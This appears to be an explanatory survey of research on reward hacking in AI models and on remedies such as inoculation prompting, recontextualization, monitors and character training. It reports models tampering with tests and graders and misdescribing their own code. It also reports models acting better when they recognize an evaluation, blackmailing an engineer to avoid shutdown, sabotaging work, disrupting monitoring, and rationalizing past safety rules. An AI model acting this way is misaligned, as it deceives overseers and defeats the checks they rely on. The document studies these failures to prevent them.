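The newest models cheat much less than many of their rivals. Press reports of this in December 2026 drew on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists the share of runs in which each agent cheated. The rates are 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The seven models with the lowest rates are all from OpenAI or Anthropic.

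Faisal describes the test as having 25 scenarios from 11 environments, with each variant run five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared storage area deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The agent could have been reckless or wanted to look successful, but the test scores both cases the same.

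Rates also vary widely between tests. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 13 older models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Some current models score higher than that in Gray Swan's testing. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

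A low cheating rate is good for users whatever the agent's motive, but several different changes could produce it. Suppose the coding agent's cheating falls from 40% to 1% between versions. Its developers may have succeeded in making it care about users. They may instead have repaired their graders, so that an agent that cares only about its grade now scores better by doing honest work. The agent may also have become skilled enough to pass the tests honestly, or better at recognizing tests and hiding its shortcuts.

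Some evidence suggests that a model's behaviour can depend on whether it recognizes a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task designed to tempt them into a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line made little difference to Fable 5.1, the model's predecessor, which took the shortcut 57% of the time without it and 53% with it.

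If recognizing a test unprompted has the same effect as being told about it, and Fable 5.2 recognizes a fraction *r* of such tests, its measured rate of cheating will be

7*r* + 34(1 − *r*) per cent.

For *r* = 0.8, this is about 12%, roughly a third of the rate when the model doesn't suspect anything. The calculation is no more reliable than the experiment behind it, which tested one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

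Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on the wider benchmark that includes this task, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. In Gray Swan's test, the two models tied at 4.1%. Fable 5.2 was also less honest than it first appeared. The numbers in its descriptions of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, and the differences changed what the code did. At first, peralice believed the descriptions and assumed the graders had a bug.

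In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs that awareness of being tested shaped the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema points out that the figure doesn't show how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether the change was for better or worse.

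However, behaving better when tested doesn't prove that a model seeks reward. The line about a benchmark may have reminded Fable 5.2 that shortcuts are dishonest, or led it to conclude that the user wanted an honest attempt. Højmark and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when they changed only one belief. A more informative experiment would tell some copies that the benchmark rewards shortcuts and others that it rewards honest work, and tell both groups clearly that the user wants honest work.

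Vaid ran a similar test on teams of agents, showing them a teammate's cheat and changing only the label giving its outcome. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labelled as accepted, as pure reward-seekers would. But most also copied it when it was labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. An agent that cared only about acceptance would have no reason to repeat a rejected cheat, so imitation probably accounts for part of the cheating.

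## Changing the context in which behaviour is rewarded

A policy-gradient update depends on the reward, the prompt that training pairs with the output, and any reasoning the model wrote before its answer. Developers can change the prompt without changing the grader.

### Honest answers that taught hacking

Turner's research group tested whether a model could learn to game its tests from examples in which it never gamed them. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems along with their test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that case specially. A system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's request) told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. With this prompt, 28% of its answers were hacks.

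To remove the hacks, the group then sampled ten answers to each problem, used another language model to select honest ones, and checked many of the remaining 146 examples by hand. Fine-tuning the model on these examples made it hack less than before on new problems of the same kind when they kept the system prompt in the examples, but significantly more when they deleted it.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the answers. The model mentioned the test cases in half of its reasoning traces. In 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it noticed that one was wrong. In one trace, the model considered building a workaround for the incorrect tests, then wrote a correct function anyway. But most traces were less suspicious. The group drew ten at random and thought seven looked innocent.

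If *r* is the reasoning, *a* the answer and *x* the prompt, then

log π(*r*, *a* | *x*) = log π(*r* | *x*) + log π(*a* | *r*, *x*).

Fine-tuning raises both terms. The model becomes more likely to think about passing tests when nothing in the prompt asks it to, and more likely to answer honestly after such thoughts. Suppose a model considers special-casing in 10% of attempts and goes ahead in half of those, so it hacks 5% of the time. If training makes it consider special-casing in 40% of attempts but go ahead in only 30% of those, it will hack 12% of the time. But if it already considered special-casing in 90% of attempts, and training raises this to 95% while reducing how often it then goes ahead from 50% to 30%, hacking falls from 45% to about 29%.

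The same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. In every model, deleting the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it.

Turner counts the experiment as a success for the idea that reward strengthens the computations behind a rewarded act. Every answer was honest, but training also strengthened the inclination to consider cheating. He says the idea led him to predict that such an experiment would work.

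Commenters disputed how much credit shard theory deserves. Some pointed out that researchers were discussing policies that earn high reward for the wrong reasons well before 2022, and one said that earlier experiments had already produced bad behaviour from perfect labels. Another commenter distinguished two claims that Turner's reading conflates. The first is that training on written reasoning makes that reasoning more likely, which is true because the reasoning is part of the output. The second is that training also strengthens the hidden computation that produced the output, which might not be true because gradient descent makes whatever change most easily produces that output. The experiment supports only the first claim, and Turner had already withdrawn the second as a general rule.

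The labels in this experiment separated honest answers from hacks almost perfectly. The training signal never favoured a hack, but it treated all honest answers alike, whatever reasoning came before them. The researchers don't think this gap in the training signal is why leading models hack today. They tested only one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and did not try training on the answers without the reasoning.

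### Recontextualization

Developers can also use this effect to their advantage. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* proposes generating outputs under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, scoring them as usual, and training on them as if the prompt had permitted it. For example, developers could tell the coding agent never to hard-code answers while it writes its programs. Before updating the weights, they would replace that instruction with one to pass the tests by any means.

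Recontextualization samples an output *y* under the discouraging prompt, *x*<sub>gen</sub>, but multiplies its advantage *A*(*y*) by the gradient for the permissive prompt, *x*<sub>train</sub>. The weights therefore move along

*A*(*y*) ∇log π(*y* | *x*<sub>train</sub>).

The discouraging prompt makes hacks rarer, so training reinforces fewer of them. If a hack does earn reward, the update directly raises its probability only under a prompt that permits it. Training also makes honest programs more likely under the permissive prompt, and the hope is that a model that learns to be honest when cheating is permitted will also be honest without that permission.

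Because the outputs come from one prompt and the update applies to another, the average update is no longer the gradient of expected reward. The method can therefore train a model on a misspecified reward without the model ending up gaming it. But a hack still gets a higher advantage than honest work, so making hacks rarer may only delay gaming. The researchers recognize that the method may weaken over long training runs if the model starts to behave the same way under both prompts, though they have not seen this happen.

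In their first task, users asked for a piece of writing and mentioned a measure that is easy to game, such as the number of keywords. A judging model scored answers only on that measure, and the researchers trained GPT-4.1-mini on the highest-scoring of 50 answers. Gaming increased whenever they used the same prompt to generate answers and to train on them, even if that prompt discouraged gaming. When they generated answers with a prompt that discouraged gaming and trained on them with one that encouraged it, the gaming score fell by 0.34 points on a ten-point scale, and the answers remained good.

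The second task was programming, again with one wrong test. Ordinary training raised the share of hacks to as much as 33%. The best version of recontextualization produced about 11% hacks and more than 53% correct solutions. Recontextualization helped even without selection for reward, so part of the benefit probably came from teaching the model to follow the discouraging instruction when it was absent. It also made models less likely to tell users what they want to hear (sycophancy) or to overwrite functions that check a program.

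Another experiment tested deception, using a lie detector that caught 70% of lies. In the training labels, an undetected lie scored 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a lie with probability *q*, the lie scores 2 − 3*q* on average, so lying scores higher than telling the truth once the model finds lies that the detector catches less than a third of the time. Ordinary training increased deception by up to 48.6 percentage points, while one version of recontextualization reduced it by 1.7. But even random instructions could help, because a mismatch between the prompts interacts with GRPO's limit on policy changes and slows learning. The wording of the prompts therefore explains only part of the result.

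Recontextualization is less useful when the reward is already good. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training cut deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, compared with 6.0% for recontextualization, and also earned more true reward. Recontextualization can also make a model worse at following instructions. In the deception experiment, every training example included an instruction to lie, but only a quarter of the model's answers were deceptive at first, so the model could have learned that it didn't have to follow instructions.

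### Asking for the hack

Inoculation prompting also uses a permissive prompt in training, but it doesn't need a discouraging one while the model writes. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied it to supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce existing answers. They trained a small Qwen model on programs that all hard-coded the expected result, and added an instruction to the training prompts to write code that works only on the given test. When tested without that instruction, the model hacked less than one trained on the same programs without the instruction. With two of the four prompts they tried, it also solved more problems correctly than it had before training.

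The earlier two-action calculation suggests why this might work. An update raises the logit of the chosen action in proportion to one minus its probability. If the coding agent hard-codes 1% of the time, a rewarded hack raises the logit by 0.99 times the reward. If the inoculation prompt has already raised hard-coding to 95%, the increase is only 0.05 times the reward, so training changes the weights much less.

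Suppose an agent hard-codes 1% of the time under ordinary prompts before training. Training continues until it hard-codes 99% of the time under the training prompt, and half of the change in log-odds carries over to ordinary prompts. If the agent also started at 1% under the training prompt, it will end up hard-coding 50% of the time under ordinary prompts. If the training prompt already raised the rate to 95% before training, the final rate under ordinary prompts will be about 2%. A good inoculation prompt therefore elicits the bad behaviour strongly before training begins.

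Wichers and colleagues found this pattern in four of their five tests. The correlation between how strongly a prompt elicited the behaviour and how well it inoculated ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, no prompt made the untrained Qwen model hack, yet inoculation still helped, so the size of the updates can't be the whole explanation. The method was also sensitive to wording. In a test of sycophancy, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it was.

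*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work that attributes part of the benefit to using any fixed prompt in training, since a model can associate a behaviour with whatever text accompanied it. But Wichers and colleagues found unrelated instructions much less effective than instructions to perform the hack, so the meaning of the prompt matters too.

Inoculation can also work in reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues added a hint about passing the test to the arithmetic puzzles described earlier, then removed it after training. Two Qwen models fully learned to exploit the misspecified reward, tampering with the test almost every time in training, but they almost never did so without the hint.

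### Stopping hacks and stopping their spread

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting for a different purpose. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told models about possible hacks through prompts or documents, then trained them on coding tasks from the company's production training. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) reports that the models learned to hack and then misbehaved in unrelated situations. They sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious actors and pretended to accept their training. Researchers call this spread from a narrow bad habit emergent misalignment.

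Three remedies worked in the Anthropic study: preventing the hacking, varied safety training, and inoculation prompting. Models trained with inoculation prompting still learned to hack, but they didn't develop the other misbehaviour. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites Anthropic's risk reports as saying that the company used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

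A method can stop misbehaviour from spreading without preventing proxy gaming. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) point out that the Anthropic study didn't examine whether inoculated models still hacked once the prompt was removed. Kohonen argues that developers should use inoculation only to stop training from generalizing badly, and prefers recontextualization for reducing hacking.

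Attempts to reproduce the Anthropic result have had mixed success. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), trained open models at the UK's AI Security Institute. The models learned to hack reliably, but their wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One framed a colleague for a compliance breach in 65% of trials, but tried to disrupt a monitoring system in only 4%. The researchers also compared six prompts on a small model, and misbehaviour on these two tests was most frequent with inoculation prompts. They consider this result unclear, partly because they used a penalty on policy changes that may itself have reduced the spread of misbehaviour.

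Yudelson and Ivanov trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on more varied coding tasks, without telling the models about any hacks. Both learned to hack often, but neither developed wider misalignment. gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and in one set of tasks it replaced a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success. Yudelson and Ivanov then tried the reverse of inoculation, telling the model that hacking was unsafe and unacceptable while continuing to reward it. Hacking dropped briefly and then recovered, the model's behaviour elsewhere barely changed, and the model never mentioned the prohibition in its reasoning.

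This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that what a model learns from a rewarded act depends on what the act means in context. If that were right, hacking despite a strong moral warning should have taught the model to be bad. The model may have begun to ignore the prompt, in which case changing the prompt midway through a run may not help once a habit is well established.

### Documents instead of prompts

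A prompt protects only the training runs that include it, so researchers have tried to build the same message into the model beforehand. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Arun Jose and Julian Stastny used the invented documents described earlier that present reward hacking as compatible with good values. The documents seemed to work at first. The model spoke well of reward hacking, defended this view in debate, and approved of its own hacks more than the original model did.

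After reinforcement learning on hackable tasks, though, the model trained on the documents was more misaligned than models that learned to hack without that training. Its overall misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for the other models. Inoculation prompts in the same environment kept scores close to those of models that never learned to hack.

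Jose and Stastny also wrote documents saying that reward hackers favour consequentialist ethics, which judges acts by their results. A model trained on these documents did become more consequentialist when it then learned to hack. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association but can't easily overcome an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that a model learns in pretraining. The experiment used one model and far fewer documents than a large developer could, so it doesn't rule out the approach.

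*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a better result. One set of documents about unsafe behaviour kept misalignment near its minimum outside the inoculated context in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one run. Other sets of documents were less reliable, so the content evidently matters. This method still relies on separating an inoculated context from ordinary use, which Jose and Stastny did not attempt with their documents.

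### When the old context returns

A model that has learned to misbehave only in a certain context can also misbehave in similar contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography. They inoculated some versions by including a system prompt during training that told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in a particular format. Most inoculated versions rarely or never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did when given the training prompt again. Some also did when the prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters, apparently because the wording was similar.

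This could be a problem for developers who tell a deployed coding agent not to exploit the tests, since that instruction might resemble the inoculation prompt closely enough to bring the hack back. However, Dubiński and colleagues studied supervised training, mostly on answers the model had not written itself. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When it learned from its own answers, as it would in reinforcement learning, the exact training prompt elicited misaligned replies 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when it learned from another model's answers. Prompts with a similar form or the opposite meaning no longer had any effect. A second model did not benefit in the same way.

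### Giving the pressure somewhere to go

*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* proposes deliberately teaching a model to want a good score on its current task, alongside a desire to do what its users intend. When the reward is flawed, training can then strengthen the desire for a score without changing the desire to do what users intend. After training, developers tell the model that it will get full marks whatever it does, so it has no reason to hack.

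Llama 3.3 70B learned this character from documents and 200 worked examples before reinforcement learning on coding problems with a wrong test. It then hacked in about 10% of attempts when told that its score was guaranteed. The best general inoculation prompt left hacking at about 50%, while a prompt that named the exact hack reduced it to about 0%. The comparison gives the spillway method an advantage, because the inoculated models had no preparatory training. Without the 200 examples, the model given spillway training hacked nearly every time. Those examples showed the same kind of hack that the flawed tests later rewarded, and developers might not know in advance which kind to show.

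### Compared with correcting the reward

Wong, Engels and Nanda built a benchmark that compares inoculation directly with fixing the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems. The prompt named the function that would test the program, and the model could replace that function with one of its own. At first, the model did this or tried to in 0.09% of answers. After 200 training steps with no remedy, it hacked 79% of the time. When they closed the loophole instead, hacking stayed near zero.

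They also left the loophole open and used a monitor to detect hacks. In some runs they subtracted a penalty from the reward for each detected hack, and in others they screened those answers out of the update. When the monitor was perfect, the hacking rate was about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with screening, and the models ended up better at programming than the one trained without the loophole.

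Hacking grew even under perfect screening, even though no detected hack could affect the weights. Wong and colleagues counted an answer as a hack only if the program was wrong, so answers that solved the problem correctly but also replaced the test function still earned full reward. The model replaced the function more often, and hacking gradually increased with it. As in the perfect-labels experiment, rewarding only correct answers strengthened something that made cheating more likely.

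Imperfect monitors did less well. With a monitor that was 90% accurate, one of three runs learned to hack, and the average hacking rate was 15%. The penalty was the same size as the reward for a correct answer. If that reward is 1 and the monitor misjudges 10% of hacks and 10% of honest attempts, a hack earns 0.1 on average, an honest failure −0.1 and an honest success 0.9. A model that can solve the problem does best by solving it, but one that can't does best by hacking. Under these assumptions, the penalty would have to be above 1.25 to make hacking worse than failing honestly. A language-model judge with only about 50% accuracy still gave some protection when used for penalties, because it caught most hacks. But it also penalized many honest answers, and the models learned less. A probe worked surprisingly well as a monitor, and a later section covers this method.

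In *Steering RL Training*, inoculation prompting was less reliable than a good monitor. Some runs produced models that rarely hacked once the prompt was removed, while others produced models that hacked almost every time, so a single successful run is weak evidence that the method works. The most protective prompt described the loophole explicitly, but it also reduced programming ability the most. The paper used only three runs per method and a small model with its written reasoning turned off, so it remains uncertain how inoculation would perform on a leading model.

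### How much developers need to know

Each method requires some knowledge of what is wrong with the reward.

| Method | What developers need to know |
|---|---|
| Closing the loophole | The exact flaw |
| Penalties or screening | How to recognize most hacks among all training outputs |
| Specific inoculation | Which hack the model will find |
| General inoculation | That the model may game the tests |
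| Recontextualization | The general kind of misbehaviour to expect |
| Spillway motivations | Some examples of similar hacks |

If developers know exactly what a flaw is, they should usually fix it. They may still want to change the context if a repair would be too expensive, or if they worry that training against a monitor will teach the model to evade it. Some flaws are well known but hard to remove. For example, human raters tend to prefer flattering answers, and there is no obvious way to collect ratings free of that bias.

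Recontextualization has the best evidence of working when developers know only vaguely how a model might cheat. In its writing task, a general instruction to overfit the evaluation criteria reduced gaming more than an instruction that named the cheat for each task. In reinforcement learning, inoculation has so far worked better with specific prompts than with general ones. This limits inoculation's value, because a developer who can name the hack can probably also detect it.

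Developers also need to check whether the prompts worked. This check is another proxy, but it is under less optimization pressure than a reward because developers can apply it after training, slowly and by hand. If the model hacks in 1% of attempts, a careful review of 300 answers will find at least one hack about 95% of the time. The review has to include prompts that resemble those used in training, because an inoculated model may hack only in response to such prompts.

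## Training character and reasons, then rewarding the opposite

Inoculation prompting and recontextualization change the prompt that accompanies a reward. Character training starts earlier and trains the model on a written account of its values, which Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls a Model Spec. If it works, the model has learned reasons not to exploit a flawed reward before it is trained on one.

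### From a written constitution to a trained model

A full pipeline has three stages. First, a language model writes many articles, stories and other documents about the constitution, and developers train their model on them much as in pretraining. Researchers call this midtraining when it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. Next, developers fine-tune the model on example conversations in which an assistant acts on the constitution, often explaining why. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, in which a judging model scores each answer by how well it follows the constitution.

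Developers often produce the examples by context distillation. The model answers a question *x* with the constitution *k* in its prompt, sampling its answer *y* from π(*y* | *k*, *x*). Developers discard the poor answers and train the model to give the rest without the constitution in its prompt, which raises log π(*y* | *x*). Recontextualization similarly changes the prompt between sampling and training.

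### Good actions with and without reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) set out to fix a failure in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test. In the test, an AI agent with access to a company's email learns that the engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. The researchers concluded that in other settings the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining, where AIs in stories often behave badly. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

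The researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses to similar dilemmas, keeping only those in which the model resisted the temptation to act unethically. Average misconduct on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with an extra instruction about transparency and respect for rules, and removed the instruction before training. The model still resisted in every training example, but more of the responses discussed its ethics and values. Misconduct fell to about 3%.

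Both sets of examples showed the same good choices, so the improvement probably came from the reasons, which fine-tuning strengthened along with the choices. Turner's group had found a harmful version of this effect in its experiment with honest programs. In the Anthropic experiment, the reasons appeared in the model's visible reply because the researchers had turned off its separate reasoning.

In another set of training conversations, less similar to the tests, the user faces a dilemma, such as whether to reach a reasonable goal by evading oversight, and the assistant gives advice in line with the constitution. Three million tokens (words or word fragments) of this advice worked as well as a set of tempting scenarios about 28 times as large, and the resulting model did better on a broader automated assessment. Success on tests that look nothing like the training examples is better evidence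 of a general change than success on similar tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the tempting scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in tests, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

Training a model on documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on stories in which AIs behave well, also helped. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Many described ordinary difficult conversations and explained how the AI character made its decisions, which is hard to show in a chat transcript.

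Li and colleagues isolated the effect of the documents. They fine-tuned two small models on the same preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. One model had been trained on documents that explained these preferences by affordability, and it went on to prefer cheaper items in art and transport. The other had been trained on documents that explained them by loyalty to America, and it took more pro-American political positions. The cheese examples fitted both values equally well, so the documents determined which one each model learned.

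The same researchers wrote a specification on self-preservation that drew partly on Buddhist ideas of impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. Training on documents and examples together cut misconduct in tests like the blackmail scenario from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training only on examples with written reasoning reduced it to 48% and 14%, although with enough examples it did as well on one of the models.

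Explanations also made the models less likely to reinterpret a safety rule to justify a harmful act. In one model, this happened 20% of the time when the specification gave rules alone, 12% when it added more detailed rules, and 2% when it explained the values behind the rules.

### From blackmail to proxy gaming

Blackmail isn't proxy gaming, and as far as the researchers could tell, nothing in Claude's training had rewarded it. Like an underspecified reward, the training left open how the model should act in unfamiliar situations, and the documents and reasons supplied the missing guidance. Kutasov and colleagues write that they neither claim nor believe that their methods would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking in environments that encourage it.

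An earlier Anthropic experiment, from 2025, measured gaming more directly. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote one set of documents about a Claude that always exploits its reward and another about a Claude that never does. Neither set included demonstrations. In their largest model, hacking on tasks that invited it rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the pro-hacking documents and fell to 3.5% after training on the anti-hacking ones. The anti-hacking documents also raised the share of responses containing reasoning about reward from 0.5% to 2.2%, which the researchers attribute to documents that presented serving the user as the best way to maximize reward.

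More realistic training afterwards weakened these effects. Hu and colleagues also trained the models in a simple reinforcement learning environment whose grader accepted both proper solutions and hacks, and every model began to hack more. The grader gave both the same reward, but hacks may have been easier to get right and so received more reward on average.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, found a larger effect with rewards for good character. They replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The model outscored one trained on the usual data with the same computing power in 44 of 53 tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher.

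In a stricter version, the special conversations were all about health. That model scored 0.40 for not gaming impossible programming tasks, where passing the tests requires cheating, compared with 0.14 for the model trained on ordinary data. Giving medical advice is very different from editing a test file, so the training seems to have changed something general. But the model still cheated a lot, and the researchers didn't test what would happen to the trait if most of the other training rewarded hacks.

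In *Beneficial Trait RL*, an open replication, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of the OpenAI model used in earlier experiments. Their results on other models were much weaker, perhaps because their data was not good enough to improve newer models or because those models had less room to improve.

### A reward for breaking the rules

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether character training withstands a misspecified reward. They put gpt-oss-20b through all three stages of the pipeline, using a constitution with five rules. Two rules give the model harmless new preferences, for America and for six kinds of cheese, which makes it easy to check whether the training worked. The other three require it to be honest, to avoid helping anyone cause serious harm, and never to game an evaluation.

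The rule on evaluations closely fits the coding agent's case. It forbids satisfying a test suite, metric or grader without doing the task. Under its longer version, the model should also treat "this would pass" and "this is done" as separate questions.

The model adopted the preferences almost completely. It also gamed scores less on School of Reward Hacks, a set of short text tasks with easily exploited scores, such as a thank-you note graded by counting words like "grateful". But on programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, it hacked about as often as the original model, so the rule had not carried over to this kind of work even before anyone rewarded breaking it.

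Khursheed and colleagues then applied opposing RL, reinforcement learning that rewards breaking the rules taught by character training. In one experiment, they rewrote harmful requests as mathematics problems and rewarded the model for answering them fully. They still penalized harmful answers to the same requests in plain language, so the reward favoured misbehaviour only in a recognizable context.

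On new requests in the mathematical style, the original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The character-trained models had reached 60% by then, and by step 120 they gave harmful answers about as often as the original. When the researchers also rewarded following the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate at step 120 was 65%.

This looks like the delay calculated earlier for a hack that starts out rare but earns more. The rule against harm doesn't seem to have caused the delay, because a model whose constitution omitted that rule learned the behaviour about as slowly. Some other effect of the training may have been responsible. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and this result shows why that would be useful. Reminding the models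 of their constitution after opposing RL, either in the prompt or at the start of their reasoning, did not bring harmful answers back near their original level.

The other experiment rewarded hacking in some of the programming environments that Yudelson and Ivanov had used. On one set of impossible programming tasks, the original model's hacking rate rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to hack such tasks, but on School of Reward Hacks they hacked about half as often as the original model after the same training. Character training therefore reduced gaming mainly on tasks unlike those where hacking had been rewarded.

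The researchers next devoted about a quarter of the training to questions about the constitution, including some about not gaming a metric, and rewarded good answers. Hacking on the impossible programming tasks did not fall. If the other three quarters of training consists of hackable tasks, then to offset their effect, each unit of training on questions has to reduce the inclination to hack code three times as much as each unit on hackable tasks increases it. That is a large effect to expect from single-turn conversations that involve no programming. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that rewarding adherence to the constitution in longer, agentic tasks might work better.

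The programming result fits Baum's warning that a model may follow rules only in alignment training, but it doesn't show that the model drew this distinction deliberately. An ordinary failure to generalize from conversation to code would produce the same result.

The models kept some of what they had learned. After training to answer harmful requests, the original model lied more on an honesty test, but the character-trained models lied barely more than before. The cheese preference mostly survived both kinds of opposing RL. The preference for America often weakened even when the later reward did not oppose it, so some of the losses came from further training itself.

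The conditions were deliberately severe, with every programming environment hackable and half the prompts in the other experiment using the mathematical disguise. The researchers used one 20-billion-parameter model, trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and ran character training only once for each version of the constitution. A larger model with better character training and fewer hackable tasks might resist hacking for longer, but the reward would still favour hacking whenever the model tried it.

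### Arguing the rules away

After opposing RL, 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers included reasoning that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model, so the character-trained models had not simply forgotten their rules. In one case, the reasoning described a shiv as "just a small weapon". In another, the request was about using stolen credit cards, and the reasoning was that the crime was non-lethal, so the rule against serious harm allowed an answer.

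*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* found this kind of motivated reasoning in models given principles in their prompt, and this experiment shows it in a model that learned its principles in training. Rationalizations became this common even though Khursheed and colleagues rewarded only the answers, not the reasoning, during reinforcement learning.

Suppose, for example, that character training makes the coding agent consider its rule against gaming in 90% of attempts. In 2% of those, it finds an excuse and hard-codes the answers. When it doesn't consider the rule, it hard-codes them 5% of the time. It therefore hard-codes with an excuse in 1.8% of all attempts and without considering the rule in 0.5%, so about 78% of its hacks come with an excuse. If it considered the rule in only 10% of attempts and the 2% and 5% rates stayed the same, about 4% of its hacks would come with an excuse.

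The excuses then become more common along with the rewarded hacks, and GRPO can make them still more dominant by favouring the most common kind of rewarded output. A prominent rule that is easy to reinterpret may therefore affect how the model justifies cheating more than whether it cheats.

This is a problem for the shard-theory hope that an agent will act on its values to protect them. The reasoning in most of the harmful answers referred to the value, so the value was active in that sense. But training had rewarded the outputs in which the value didn't affect the choice.

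In September 2026, Colognese and Ward gave models characters that favoured cheating, opposed it or were neutral, then rewarded them for hacking. According to Khursheed and colleagues, the anti-cheating models that learned to hack also showed more motivated reasoning. Both experiments suggest that character training can make the remaining hacks harder to detect. The pattern doesn't depend on one training method, since Colognese and Ward taught a single trait through examples, while Khursheed and colleagues taught several rules through documents, examples and a judge.

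Motivated reasoning can also enter through the training examples. koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, fine-tuned models on the reasoning and answers of a model that already rationalized its choices, and those models began to rationalize too. This could happen even when the examples were dilemmas in which either choice was allowed, so a developer who removed every example that broke a rule might still pass on the habit.

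Khursheed and colleagues found that changing the reasons in their constitution made little difference to harmful answers, hacking or motivated reasoning after opposing RL. They compared three versions: one gave no reasons, another said that the rules held because the constitution imposed them, and a third derived the other rules from loyalty to America. Earlier tests by Li and colleagues, in which explanations reduced the reinterpretation of rules, had suggested that better reasons might help.

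The two findings are compatible. Li and colleagues tested models that had not been rewarded for breaking their rules, so an explanation could settle what an ambiguous rule meant. When RL opposed the rules, the models got more reward by finding a reading that permitted the forbidden act. Loyalty to America is also a roundabout reason for not helping someone commit a crime, and a more direct reason might withstand that training better. These results support the advice of Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, to be humble about how well anyone can currently predict the effects of training aimed at motivations.

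### What survives later training

Whether a trained character lasts depends partly on the training that follows. In *Teaching Claude Why*, the benefits of constitutional documents persisted through reinforcement learning, and the models continued to improve. But the reinforcement learning environments were designed to reward harmless behaviour, so they pushed the models in the same direction as the documents.

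Training that neither rewards nor opposes good character can also erase the effect. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained two copies of a model similar in size to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of stories, articles and other documents. One copy's documents described AIs that chose well, and the other's described AIs that chose badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then received reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

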